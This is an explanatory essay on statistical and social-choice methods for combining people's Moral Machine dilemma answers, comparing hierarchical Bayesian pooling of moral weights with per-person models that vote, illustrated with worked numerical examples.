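# Combining people's dilemma choices: hierarchical Bayesian pooling of moral weights compared with voting over separate models

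## Dilemma choices, moral weights, and the difference between estimating and deciding

Researchers who want to know how a machine should act in a moral dilemma often ask many people what they would choose. The answers alone do not provide a rule, because people disagree, most of them answer only a few questions, and the machine will later face dilemmas that nobody was asked about. One way to address this is to fit a model that describes people by moral weights, which are numbers representing how much each feature of an outcome (a child saved, a law broken) counts for a person. Someone must then turn many people's weights into one decision.

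Two papers set out different ways to combine people's dilemma choices. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate model for each person and treated the models as voters. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) treated each person's moral weights as draws from a group distribution and estimated the individual weights and the distribution together. Both teams used answers from the same website, and three researchers (Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan) belonged to both. The two approaches partly compete, but much of the contrast disappears once estimating what each person would choose is separated from deciding what to do on behalf of everyone.

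### The Moral Machine

On the Moral Machine website, visitors judge accidents involving a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and a full session has 13 scenarios.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built the scenarios from 20 types of character: men, women, boys, girls, elderly people, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session contains one random scenario and two scenarios on each of six contrasts (pets against humans, higher against lower social status, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, more lives against fewer). The scenarios also vary in whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the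 pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no signal, and whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve. Awad and colleagues count about 25.6 million distinct combinations, excluding the random scenarios. Each visitor sees only a tiny fraction of these, and one session includes just two scenarios designed to test the value of youth against age.

Noothigattu's team ran its voting system on the full dataset of 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The site kept growing, and Awad and colleagues later reported 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. People can play as many sessions as they like or leave in the middle of one, but the average stays close to a single session. Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on far smaller samples from the site, including 99 people from Denmark with 1,287 answers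 and a pool of 10,000 people with 13 answers each.

### From an outcome to a choice probability

The dilemmas are pictures of a crossing, so both methods first convert each outcome into a list of numbers. Noothigattu and colleagues used 23: one for passenger or pedestrian, one for legality, a count for each of the 20 character types, and the total number of characters. Kim and colleagues also translated the characters into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", so an answer about her also gives information about male doctors, which helps when answers are scarce.

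A person's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. This simple form makes strong assumptions. It assumes that saving four children is worth exactly four times as much as saving one, and that saving a child adds the same amount to the score whether or not the child crossed on red. Crossing on red has its own weight and is a separate term in the sum.

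People are not perfectly consistent, so the model does not predict that a person always picks the higher score. It turns the score difference D between two outcomes into a probability. Kim's team used the logistic curve (the logit model):

P(choose the first outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

Noothigattu's team used the normal curve (the probit model). They assume that a person's momentary feeling about each outcome varies around its score with variance one half. The difference between two such feelings then has variance one, which gives

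P(choose the first outcome) = Φ(D)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. In both versions a difference of zero means a coin flip.

Take an invented dilemma with two features, the number of children saved and the number of people saved who crossed on red. If the car swerves, it saves one child who ran across on red. If it stays on course, it saves one adult who crossed on green. The first outcome has the features (1, 1) and the second has (0, 0). Suppose Ana's weights are 3.0 for a child and −0.5 for a red-light crosser. Swerving scores 2.5 for her and staying scores 0, so D is 2.5. The logit model gives her a 92 percent chance of choosing to swerve, and the probit model gives 99 percent. (In practice the two curves agree better than this, because logit weights come out roughly 1.7 times as large when both models are fitted to the same answers.)

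Doubling Ana's weights would not change which outcome she favours in any dilemma, but it would raise the logit model's estimate of her chance of swerving to above 99 percent. The ratios between the weights represent her priorities, while their overall size represents how reliably she follows them. That size will matter when we add other people's weights to hers.

Ana does not have these numbers in her head. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on who should receive a donated kidney, participants chose which of five strategies best matched their own thinking. Many chose the one that assigns weights to features and adds them up. When asked further, they could say which features mattered more but could not give precise weights.

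### Estimating what each person would choose

There are three basic ways to estimate weights from answers. A separate fit uses only one person's answers and finds the weights that make those answers most probable. This lets each person's weights differ freely from everyone else's, but on the Moral Machine it means estimating 23 weights from about 14 answers.

A common fit instead pools everybody's answers and estimates a single set of weights, as if one person had given them all. This provides plenty of data, but it ignores how Ana's weights differ from other people's, so the model predicts the same choice for her as for the person who disagrees with her most.

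The hierarchical model is a compromise between them. It gives each person individual weights but assumes that these come from a group distribution, a multivariate normal whose mean and covariance it estimates at the same time as the weights. When a person has made few choices, their estimated weights depend more on the group. Statisticians have long used this approach. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models*, by Gelman and Hill, presents it as a middle way between "complete pooling" (the common fit) and "no pooling" (separate fits). Kim and colleagues tested their model against these alternatives, using two common fits and one separate fit.

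The "person" in such a model can be a whole country. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country to Moral Machine answers, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, leaving out any country with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios. This approach pools answers within each country but fits each country separately. It solves the shortage of answers per voter but hides disagreements among a country's citizens.

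### Deciding for everyone

Even if we knew everyone's true weights, we would still not have a decision. Suppose two more invented people, Ben and Carla, face the dilemma. Ben gives a child a weight of 0.6 and a red-light crosser −1.5, so his score difference is −0.9. Carla gives them 1.0 and −2.0, so hers is −1.0. Both lean weakly towards staying on course.

In a hard vote, each person's model counts as one vote for the option it scores highest, so the car stays on course by two votes to one. A soft vote splits each model's vote according to the probability it gives each option. With the logit curve, Ana's model contributes 0.92 of a vote to swerving, Ben's 0.29 and Carla's 0.27. Swerving gets 49.4 percent and narrowly loses. Weight averaging decides using the mean of the three people's weights, which is 1.53 for a child and −1.33 for a red-light crosser. The difference is +0.2, so the car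 swerves.

Weight averaging and hard voting lead to different victims, even though the people and their weights are the same. Ana prevails under weight averaging because her weights are large, but no vote can give her more than one vote's worth of influence. The soft vote falls between the two methods. If Ben and Carla were milder, with differences of −0.5 and −0.6, swerving would win the soft vote with 55 percent and still lose the hard vote. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) trace the problem to the fact that weight averaging in effect has people vote on the settings of a ranking formula rather than on the outcomes they care about.

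The hierarchical model also allows a group to decide by the group mean, the centre of the estimated group distribution. When everyone has answered many dilemmas, the group mean is nearly the same as the plain average of fitted weights. With few answers the two can differ, because the model gives less influence to people whose weights it estimates less precisely. This is sensible for estimation but a little odd as a way of deciding for a group, since someone who completed five sessions affects the result more than someone who stopped after six answers.

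(With three or more options on the table, a vote also needs a voting rule to turn rankings into a winner. With two options, as in the Moral Machine, the usual rules all come down to majority.)

Deciding for a group depends less on estimating each person's weights than one might expect, if the decision requires only the average. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models voters as draws from an unknown distribution of weights. It proves that, with enough voters, a single comparison per voter is enough to recover the population's average weights, even though one comparison reveals almost nothing about the voter who made it. One comparison per voter is not enough to recover how far people's weights spread around the average, but two are enough to recover the entire distribution. The proofs assume that the researcher can pose a question in any direction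 of the feature space and that everyone's weights have the same overall length. The Moral Machine does not meet the first assumption because its contrasts are fixed, and Ana's weights do not meet the second. Still, 14 answers per person can be far too few to estimate Ana's weights but enough to estimate the crowd's average.

Running a common fit involves deciding as well as estimating, though it looks like pure estimation, because a single set of weights fitted to conflicting answers has to settle the conflict somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the logistic model, fitted to pooled comparisons, implicitly combines people by Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the match is exact in the limit,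 with infinitely many comparisons and a model flexible enough to score every option freely. With sparse answers and a formula as rigid as a weighted sum, the rule is harder to identify, but whoever runs the fit has still picked one, perhaps without noticing.

### Where the two papers stand

Put the two jobs on two sides of a grid and the methods fall into place.

| How the weights are estimated | One set of weights decides | Hard vote | Soft vote |
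|---|---|---|---|
| Common fit | The fitted weights are already the group's rule | Same result, since all the models are identical | Same result |
| Separate fits | Weight averaging, the working system of Noothigattu and colleagues | Each person's own model casts one vote | The ideal that Noothigattu and colleagues approximate by averaging |
| Hierarchical model | The group mean, which Kim and colleagues estimate but do not use to decide | Each person's model votes after borrowing from the group | The same, with split votes |

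Later writers divide the field in much the same way. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) use "virtual democracy" to mean learning a model of each person and combining the predicted preferences when a dilemma comes up. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from pooling everyone's raw answers into one model and from merging the individual models directly. They say the usual default for merging models is the arithmetic mean.

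When a dilemma arises, the 2017 paper's "voting-based system" uses averaged weights instead of holding a vote among 1.3 million models. Its four-step procedure treats the soft vote as the ideal, but polling every model would take too long when a car is about to crash.

The two founding papers state that they address different stages. Kim and colleagues write that they do not discuss how to aggregate individual principles and group norms into a machine's decisions, and they call the voting paper's method a natural complement to their own. They describe that method as maximising utility for the whole group. That description fits weight averaging, which picks the option with the highest average score, better than it fits a vote. It holds only if a point on Ana's scale is worth as much as a point on Carla's.

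In a revised version of their paper, Noothigattu's team in turn acknowledges that about 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate individual models. They name the assumption of Kim's team, that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, as a way to ease the problem. Together, the two groups' suggestions outline a combined method, which is to estimate each voter's weights hierarchically and then let the voters vote. This method belongs in the bottom right of the grid, and neither paper carried it out.

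The stages are not fully independent, though. Before the vote, a hierarchical model pulls the estimate for a person who has given few answers towards the group mean. In the invented dilemma, the mean of the three score differences is +0.2, which favours swerving. If Carla had given only one or two answers, the pull could move her estimate above zero, and her vote would then count for swerving even though she opposes it.

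## Drawing each person's weights from a group distribution

In Kim and colleagues' model, the pull that could change Carla's vote comes from the group distribution. Its strength depends on how many dilemmas a person has answered and on whom the analyst includes in the group.

### The model step by step

Kim's team describes each outcome by 24 counts. Twenty give the number of characters saved of each type, and the other four cover circumstances, such as how many of those people were crossing on red. The team uses an 18-by-24 table of zeros and ones to convert the counts into totals for 18 abstract features. If swerving saves two elderly men and an elderly woman, the total for "old" is 3. The team fixed this table in advance and left the question of how people acquire such features to later work.

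Let x be the 18 differences between the totals for swerving and the totals for staying on course, and let w be a person's 18 weights. The score difference D is the sum of each difference multiplied by its weight. The logistic curve converts D into the probability that the person chooses to swerve.

So far this could be a separate fit. The group enters with the next line, which applies to every person i:

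w_i ~ Normal(m, Σ)

Here m is the group mean, a list of 18 average weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the variance of one weight, so a large entry means that people disagree a lot about that feature. The off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of weights vary together.

A Bayesian model also needs priors, which are distributions for the unknown quantities before anyone has answered. For the group mean, Kim's team chose a normal distribution centred on zero with the same covariance Σ. This is a weak prior. If the researchers knew everyone's weights exactly, it would count as much as one extra group member who cared about nothing. (It counts for more when the weights are uncertain, as they are after 13 answers.)

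The paper uses the LKJ (Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe) distribution as the prior for Σ, with its parameter set to 2. LKJ is a distribution over correlations only, and the paper does not give a separate prior for the variances. A parameter of 1 would make all correlation matrices equally likely, while 2 mildly favours weak correlations. With 18 features, the prior constrains each pair more than this suggests, putting 95 percent of its probability on a correlation between −0.42 and 0.42. The model therefore estimates a strong correlation between two weights only if the answers give quite clear evidence of one.

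Bayes' rule then combines all of this into one joint posterior, the distribution of every unknown quantity given the answers:

P(all w, m, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | all w) × P(all w | m, Σ) × P(m | Σ) × P(Σ)

The first factor is the product of the probabilities of the choices people made. It favours weights that explain each person's answers. The second factor favours weights close to the group mean, where "close" depends on how much people in the group vary. Someone who gave few or contradictory answers contributes little to the first factor, so the second largely determines their weights.

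Kim's team fitted the model to its random sample of 99 Danish respondents. The fit has to estimate 1,782 individual weights (99 people times 18), 18 group means and up to 171 distinct entries in the covariance matrix. These unknowns outnumber the 1,287 answers, each of which is only a choice between two options. Fitting each person separately would be unlikely to work with so little data. The hierarchical fit works because the group distribution constrains the individual weights.

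The team plotted the Danish group mean, the covariance matrix and the differing weights of three respondents. These plots illustrate the model's output but not its accuracy, because nobody knows the respondents' true weights and the team tested the model's predictions on a different sample.

### How strong the pull is

The full model has no simple formula for a person's estimated weights, but a version with a single weight does. Suppose a separate fit gives an estimate of someone's weight, with a normally distributed error whose variance we know. Suppose also that the weights in the group follow a normal distribution. Then the best estimate is a compromise, which Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, writes in this form:

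estimate = (1 − B) × own estimate + B × group mean

B = sampling variance / (sampling variance + group variance)

B is the amount of shrinkage. If everyone in the group had the same weight, the group variance would be zero, so B would be 1 and each person would get the group mean. If people differed without limit, B would be 0 and each person would keep their own estimate. The common fit and the separate fit are therefore two ends of one scale, as the statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* (2006).

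In an invented group, the average weight on sparing the young is 0.5, with a group variance of 1. Dora's own answers suggest a weight of −2, meaning she would rather spare the old. If she has answered only a few dilemmas, her sampling variance might be 4. Then B is 4/5 = 0.8, and her estimated weight is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0. If she has answered many, her sampling variance might be 0.25. Then B is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and her estimated weight is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −1.5.

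Dora has the same opinion in both cases, but the model erases it in the first and mostly keeps it in the second, only because she answered more questions in the second. Sampling variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so reducing it from 4 to 0.25 takes about sixteen times as many. If one session on the Moral Machine left her variance at 4, she would need about sixteen sessions for the model to mostly keep her opinion.

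"Erases" is slightly too strong, because the full posterior also includes how uncertain the estimate is. In Morris's formula, the remaining variance is the sampling variance times (1 − B), which comes to 0.8 for the Dora who answered only a few dilemmas. The model's probability that she prefers to spare the old is 31 percent before she answers anything, 50 percent after a few answers, and above 99.9 percent after many. The effect of her few answers is lost only if someone keeps the estimate of 0.0 and discards the rest of the posterior, which is easy to do when the next step needs a single set of weights per person.

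The group variance matters as much as the number of answers, and researchers have to estimate it too. The separate estimates vary across people because of real disagreement and sampling error, and in the simple case the two variances add. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and the sampling variance is 4, real disagreement accounts for a variance of only 1. Most of the apparent moral diversity in Dora's group would then be noise from short questionnaires.

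Statisticians have good evidence that this kind of estimate works on the whole. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages towards the common mean cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale) and made the prediction more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

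One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because they knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. He had batted .400, the formula lowered his estimate to .290, and he then hit .346. The raw and shrunken averages missed by almost the same amount, so shrinkage didn't improve his estimate, though it improved nearly everyone else's. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, stress that the guaranteed improvement is in the total error, and that no method can guarantee an improvement for every individual under all possible true values.

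As a remedy, Efron and Morris also tried capping how far the formula could move anyone from their own estimate. With one such cap, Clemente's prediction became .351, and the total error was still about a third of the error from the raw averages. Kim's model has no cap. In a moral survey, someone with unusual convictions who answered only a few questions is in Clemente's position.

Unequal amounts of data can also reverse the order of two estimates. In the same paper, Efron and Morris estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate also had the least reliable measurement, and shrinkage moved it from first place to twelfth. Similarly, a visitor whose few answers suggest the strongest support for the young may end up with a smaller estimated weight than someone who supports the young more mildly across many sessions.

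### What an answer about infants tells us about pregnancy

The group also affects a person's estimates through correlations among the 18 weights. Kim's team gives the example that a culture that highly values infancy should also highly value pregnancy. If the group's answers show this pattern, the covariance matrix has a positive entry for the pair, and a person's answer about one feature also shifts the estimate of their weight for the other.

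Suppose the weights on infants and pregnancy both have a group mean of 0.5 and a group variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Emil has judged some dilemmas with infants but none with a pregnant woman. The estimate of his weight on infants from his choices alone is 2.5, with a sampling variance of 1, so B is one half and the pooled estimate is 1.5, which is 1.0 above the group mean. The model raises his weight on pregnancy by 0.8 times as much, to 1.3. Without the covariance, his weight on pregnancy would have stayed at 0.5.

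Covariance between weights matters on the Moral Machine because a session includes many features only once or twice, and some not at all. The abstract features already link characters that share one, such as male and female doctors. Covariance also links features that are unrelated by definition, based only on correlations in people's answers.

The estimate is still a guess about Emil based on how other people's values correlate. The variance of his pregnancy weight has fallen only from 1 to 0.68, so the model has learned little about it. If Emil cares greatly about infants but not especially about pregnancy, the estimate will be wrong until he answers a dilemma that distinguishes the two.

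### Where the group level comes from

Kim's team took the group distribution from a theory about how children learn morality. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how a child who sees only a few decisions by a few people grows up able to judge situations that none of those people faced. They suggest that the child infers the weights people place on a few abstract relationships instead of memorising who helped whom. These relationships include kin, members of one's own group, people who have returned favours, and everyone.

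The group level, which has much the same form as in Kim's model, makes this faster because the learner can make a reasonable first guess about the next member of a group after seeing a few others.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations with a society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly observed its own relatives and its own group. It inferred their weights quickly but stayed quite uncertain about the other group's, even though it saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions in total. Pooling within a group helps little when the learner rarely observes that group.

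The theory supports only part of Kim's model. The simulations show that a learner built this way can succeed, but not that children learn this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues commit to a hierarchy in general but call the specific mathematical forms "at most provisional commitments". For simplicity, they used no correlations between weights, so the covariance in the last section comes from Kim's team.

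More recent evidence supports the idea that people see each other's values as graded weights. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants played repeated games in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money, and predicted what others would choose. A model in which people hold a continuous distribution over another person's weights, and update it by Bayes' rule after each choice, matched these predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models in which people sort others into distinct types. The study did not test whether people learn a separate average for each social group, which is the part of the theory that Kim's model borrows.

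Kim's team also left out a step in the theory of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which separates inferring other people's values from adopting them. In that theory, learners move towards the values of the people they care about, and they also revise their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added this revision because copying others alone would, over generations, only spread and average the values a society already has, and could not explain where new moral ideas come from. Kim's model includes only the inference, so its group mean describes what a group's members tend to value, and whether "group norm" should mean anything more is a separate question.

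### Who counts as the group

The hierarchical model treats the members of a group as exchangeable, which means that before seeing any answers, shuffling the names would not change the analyst's beliefs about everyone's weights. The members can still differ from one another. Michael Betancourt explains in *Hierarchical Modeling* that exchangeability usually arises because the analyst ignores information that would tell the members apart.

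Statisticians once found this hard to accept. In the 1972 discussion of Lindley and Smith's influential *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior was "practically realistic" when records show that schools differ widely. Gelman, who retells the exchange in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), agrees that knowledge of the subject is relevant, especially in modeling how the schools vary. But he thinks Kempthorne was wrong to treat exchangeability itself as the big step. The older methods also ignore the labels, since separate fits and a common fit both put everyone through the same procedure.

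That is a fair defence of exchangeability, but it does not make the choice of group harmless. With separate fits, it makes no difference to Dora's weights which group she belongs to. With a hierarchical model it can make a great deal of difference. Take the Dora who answered little, with her own estimate of −2 and a sampling variance of 4, and put her in three invented groups:

| Group the analyst chooses | Group mean | Group variance | B | Dora's estimated weight on sparing the young |
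|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her country | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Her religious community | −1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| All visitors to the website | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Her answers are the same in every row. The model estimates that she has no preference when it groups her with her country, but that she clearly favours the old when it groups her with her religious community. The last row has the same group mean as the first, but visitors from around the world disagree more with one another, so the model's estimate stays closer to her own answers.

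Kim's team writes that a group can be a country, a culture or a region with shared customs. They treated the Danish respondents as one group in the illustration and random samples from the whole website as one group in the prediction test. The same Dane could appear in both and receive different weights in each. The team did not compare groupings, so it is hard to know how much the choice of group matters in real data. The website also infers a visitor's country from the approximate location of their connection, so it would record a Danish tourist in Tokyo as a visitor from Japan.

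Analysts can make the choice less arbitrary by adding a level, so that people vary around their country's average and countries vary around a world average. Estimates for a country with few respondents then draw on data from the other countries. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes the assumption behind models of this kind as partial exchangeability, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a similar extension. Analysts can also shrink each person's estimate towards a prediction from several characteristics, such as age and country together, which Morris's formula already allows. Dora's estimate would then depend on people who share those characteristics with her, though analysts would still have to choose which characteristics to use.

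Exchangeability supports treating people's weights as draws from a common distribution, but it does not imply that this distribution is normal, so the analyst has to choose its shape. A normal distribution is convenient but fits badly if the group consists of two opposed camps.

### Adding response times

The Moral Machine records each visitor's choices and how long they take to answer. Kim's team used the response times to check the model. They took 22,451 judgments from 1,727 respondents from the United States and left out any answer that took more than 120 seconds, since visitors can leave and come back. After estimating each person's weights from the choices, they calculated how far the predicted probability of swerving was from one half. People answered faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty.

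This is an independent check, because the team did not use the response times to make the estimates. However, it did not draw the same plot for its simpler models. A model with one set of weights for everyone might well show a similar pattern, so the result supports the idea that people weigh features more than it supports the group distribution.

*Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, by Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues, estimates weights from choices and response times together. It uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence for the two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference between the options is larger. In this version, the drift depends on the person's weights on the abstract moral features. Kim and colleagues trained the model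 on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicts both choices and response times. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), presents response times as a third aid to learning from few answers, alongside abstract features and the group level.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the basic drift-diffusion model reduces exactly to the logistic curve if one ignores response times. Those times add information about the strength of a preference. A single choice shows which option Ana prefers, and a quick choice suggests that she prefers it strongly.

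This also matters for the group average. Suppose a large crowd has equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Carla, and each person answers the earlier dilemma once and anonymously. About 49.4 percent choose to swerve. A crowd in which everybody was almost indifferent, with a score difference of −0.02, would produce the same percentage, although the true average difference in the mixed crowd is +0.2. The choices alone cannot distinguish the two crowds, but response times might, because in the drift-diffusion model people like Ana would take about 27 percent less time on average than people like Ben or Carla.

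Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average weights, even with one answer per person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved a similar result without response times, but they had to assume that everyone's weights have the same overall length, which rules out a crowd where Ana feels strongly and the others mildly. Echenique's team drops that assumption and uses response times instead. In their tests on simulated data and on a data set of choices between sooner and later rewards, estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error, while their method did about as well as if they had known the threshold in advance.

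That data set contains no judgments about who should die in a car accident, and the method works only if people share the same threshold. If Ana answers quickly just because she is hasty, her preferences will look stronger than they are. Moral Machine scenarios also differ in how many characters a visitor has to take in before weighing the options. Drift-diffusion models can include a separate term for such delays, but when people answer unsupervised on a website, it is difficult to tell whether a slow response reflects a hard choice, a crowded picture or an interruption.

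## Fitting each person separately and letting the models vote

Kim's team wanted to describe how people judge dilemmas, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a system that decides them. Philosophers do not agree on what a car should do when every option kills someone, so the team proposed using the combined opinion of the public instead. Its method has four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
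2. Fit a model to each person's answers.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

The car would use the fourth step only if it had no technical way left to avoid the accident and the law did not settle the matter.

The second step uses no group distribution, so Dora's few answers alone would determine her weights, however unreliable those weights might be. The third step is the first to combine people's answers, and it determines whether any voting takes place.

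### One model per person

The team fits the probit model from earlier, which statisticians call the Thurstone-Mosteller model when it describes paired comparisons. For each person, it looks for the weights w that maximise

log-likelihood(w) = Σ log Φ(w · (x_j − z_j))

Here x_j lists the features of the outcome the person chose in comparison j, and z_j lists the features of the one they rejected. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. Because the function is concave, a search can't get stuck on a false peak, so a computer can fit models for 1.3 million people one after another.

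A function without false peaks may also have no peak at all. With about 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will often reproduce every answer a person gave. Doubling those weights makes all the answers more probable, and so does doubling them again, so the size of that person's weights depends on when the software stops searching. Statisticians usually prevent this with a penalty on large weights or with a prior, as in the hierarchical model. The team describes its fit as plain maximum likelihood, with neither. The problem would be smaller in a hard vote, where only the order of the scores counts, than when someone averages the weights.

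### The vote that the system imitates

When there are more than two options, each ballot is a ranking. In a hard vote, the ballot ranks the options by the model's scores. The person's momentary feelings vary around those scores, so in a soft vote the model gives every possible ranking a probability and splits its ballot in those proportions.

Noothigattu's team treats the soft vote as its ideal. To take this vote, the team averages everyone's split ballots, weighting each person equally, into a "mean profile" that lists every possible ranking with its share of the total vote. In its tests, the team picks the winner from this profile by Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it.

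An option's expected Borda points are simply its chances of beating each rival, added up:

Borda score of a = Σ_b (average over all people i of Φ(D_i(a, b)))

D_i(a, b) is person i's score difference between a and b. With two options, the one with an average probability above one half wins. If we treat the invented weights of Ana, Ben and Carla as probit weights, they would choose to swerve with probabilities of 99.4, 18.4 and 15.9 percent. The average is 44.6 percent, so staying on course wins.

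### Averaging the weights

A car in an emergency has no time to consult everyone's model, so the team wanted a single model to represent them all, ideally the one whose rankings come closest to the mean profile. They had no straightforward way to find that model, so they matched how much people value each outcome instead of how they rank the outcomes.

For any outcome x, the team averages people's momentary feelings about x. It then asks which single probit model gives a feeling about x closest to that average. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a summary model with weights w, the divergence works out as

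constant + (w̄ · x − w · x)²

where w̄ is the average of everyone's fitted weights. This is smallest when w equals w̄, whatever the outcome x. The summary model is therefore a probit model with the average weights.

The derivation is correct, but it matches average scores, while the ideal is to average votes. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the summary model gives swerving a 58 percent chance, but swerving gets only 44.6 percent in the soft vote.

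The summary model also loses all information about how much people disagree. If everyone has a score difference of +0.2, the result is the same as if half the people have +5 and the other half −4.6.

Speed seems a weaker argument for using a single set of weights than the paper suggests. With two options, Borda count needs one probability per person, and an ordinary processor can compute 1.3 million of those in a fraction of a second. A car could also use a random sample of 10,000 models, which would estimate the average vote to within about one percentage point. A better argument is that anyone can inspect a single set of weights before the car is on the road.

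### Why the voting rule stops mattering

In the fourth step, the team treats the summary model as a population of voters. The probability the model gives each ranking becomes the share of voters with that ranking. The team then has to choose a voting rule to pick the winner, and different rules often pick different winners from the same ballots.

The team's answer uses a relation between two options called swap dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as large a share as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The following invented shares meet the condition:

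| Ranking with A above B | Share | The same ranking with A and B exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33% | B, A, C | 25% |
| A, C, B | 17% | B, C, A | 8% |
| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 7% |

One of the proof's two parts shows that, within a single probit model, the option with the higher average score always swap-dominates the other. If A has a higher average score than B, then for any two possible scores, A is more likely to have the higher one and B the lower one than the reverse, because their scores vary by the same amount. The other options' scores are independent of these two, so a complete ranking that places A above B is also more likely than the same ranking with A and B swapped.

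The other part concerns voting rules with three modest properties. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options' names on every ballot only swaps them in the result. Under a monotonic rule, moving an option up on some ballots cannot hurt it or help another option.

Suppose such a rule accepted B and rejected A in the table. Exchanging A and B on the surplus ballots with A above B, such as the extra 8 percent in the top row, moves B up and A down, so by monotonicity A still loses. But the new ballots are the old ones with the names A and B exchanged. B won before, so by neutrality A must win now, which is a contradiction. The rule therefore cannot accept B without also accepting A.

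So every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule accepts the option with the highest average score. These rules include plurality (most first places), Borda count and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. The accepted option may tie with lower-scoring ones under some rules, but the team proves that Borda and Copeland pick only the top-scoring option or options.

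The car therefore doesn't use a voting rule when it decides. It multiplies the features of each outcome by the average weights and chooses the outcome with the highest score. Kahng and colleagues, including Noothigattu, later wrote that the summary makes the choice of rule "a nonissue". This is because the summary has already replaced the population with a single set of weights, so there are no separate models left to vote.

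When real people have different weights, the voting rule can change which option wins. Suppose 55 percent of voters rank three options A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins under Copeland's rule because it beats each rival by 55 to 45. B wins under Borda count, with an average of 1.45 points to A's 1.10, because nobody ranks it last. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, so the theorem does not apply.

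The summary has one advantage over a full vote. With average weights, removing a losing option cannot change the winner, because the other options' scores stay the same. Under Borda count, the winner can change. Suppose half the voters rank five options A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. A wins, but if B and C become impossible, D wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Noothigattu's team uses an example like this to show that a car could behave inconsistently from one dilemma to the next.

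*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) derives similar results from two weaker relations, both of which follow from swap dominance. The first holds between A and B when at least as many ballots place A above B as B above A. The second holds when A appears among the top j places at least as often as B, for every j. If a model ranks all options consistently by one of these relations, every rule that respects that relation accepts the same top option. Every rule that awards points by position, including plurality and Borda, respects the second relation.

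Respecting majorities is harder, and Kemeny's rule and several other well-known rules fail to do so on ordinary ballots, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the model orders the options consistently, these cycles disappear and many more rules agree on the winner.

Fioravanti and his co-authors suggest that a designer could justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. That justification is weaker than it sounds, because a Copeland winner here beats every rival by a majority of the summary model's imaginary voters, not of real people. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, 58 percent of those voters favour swerving, while two of the three real people oppose it.

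### How often the average agrees with the vote

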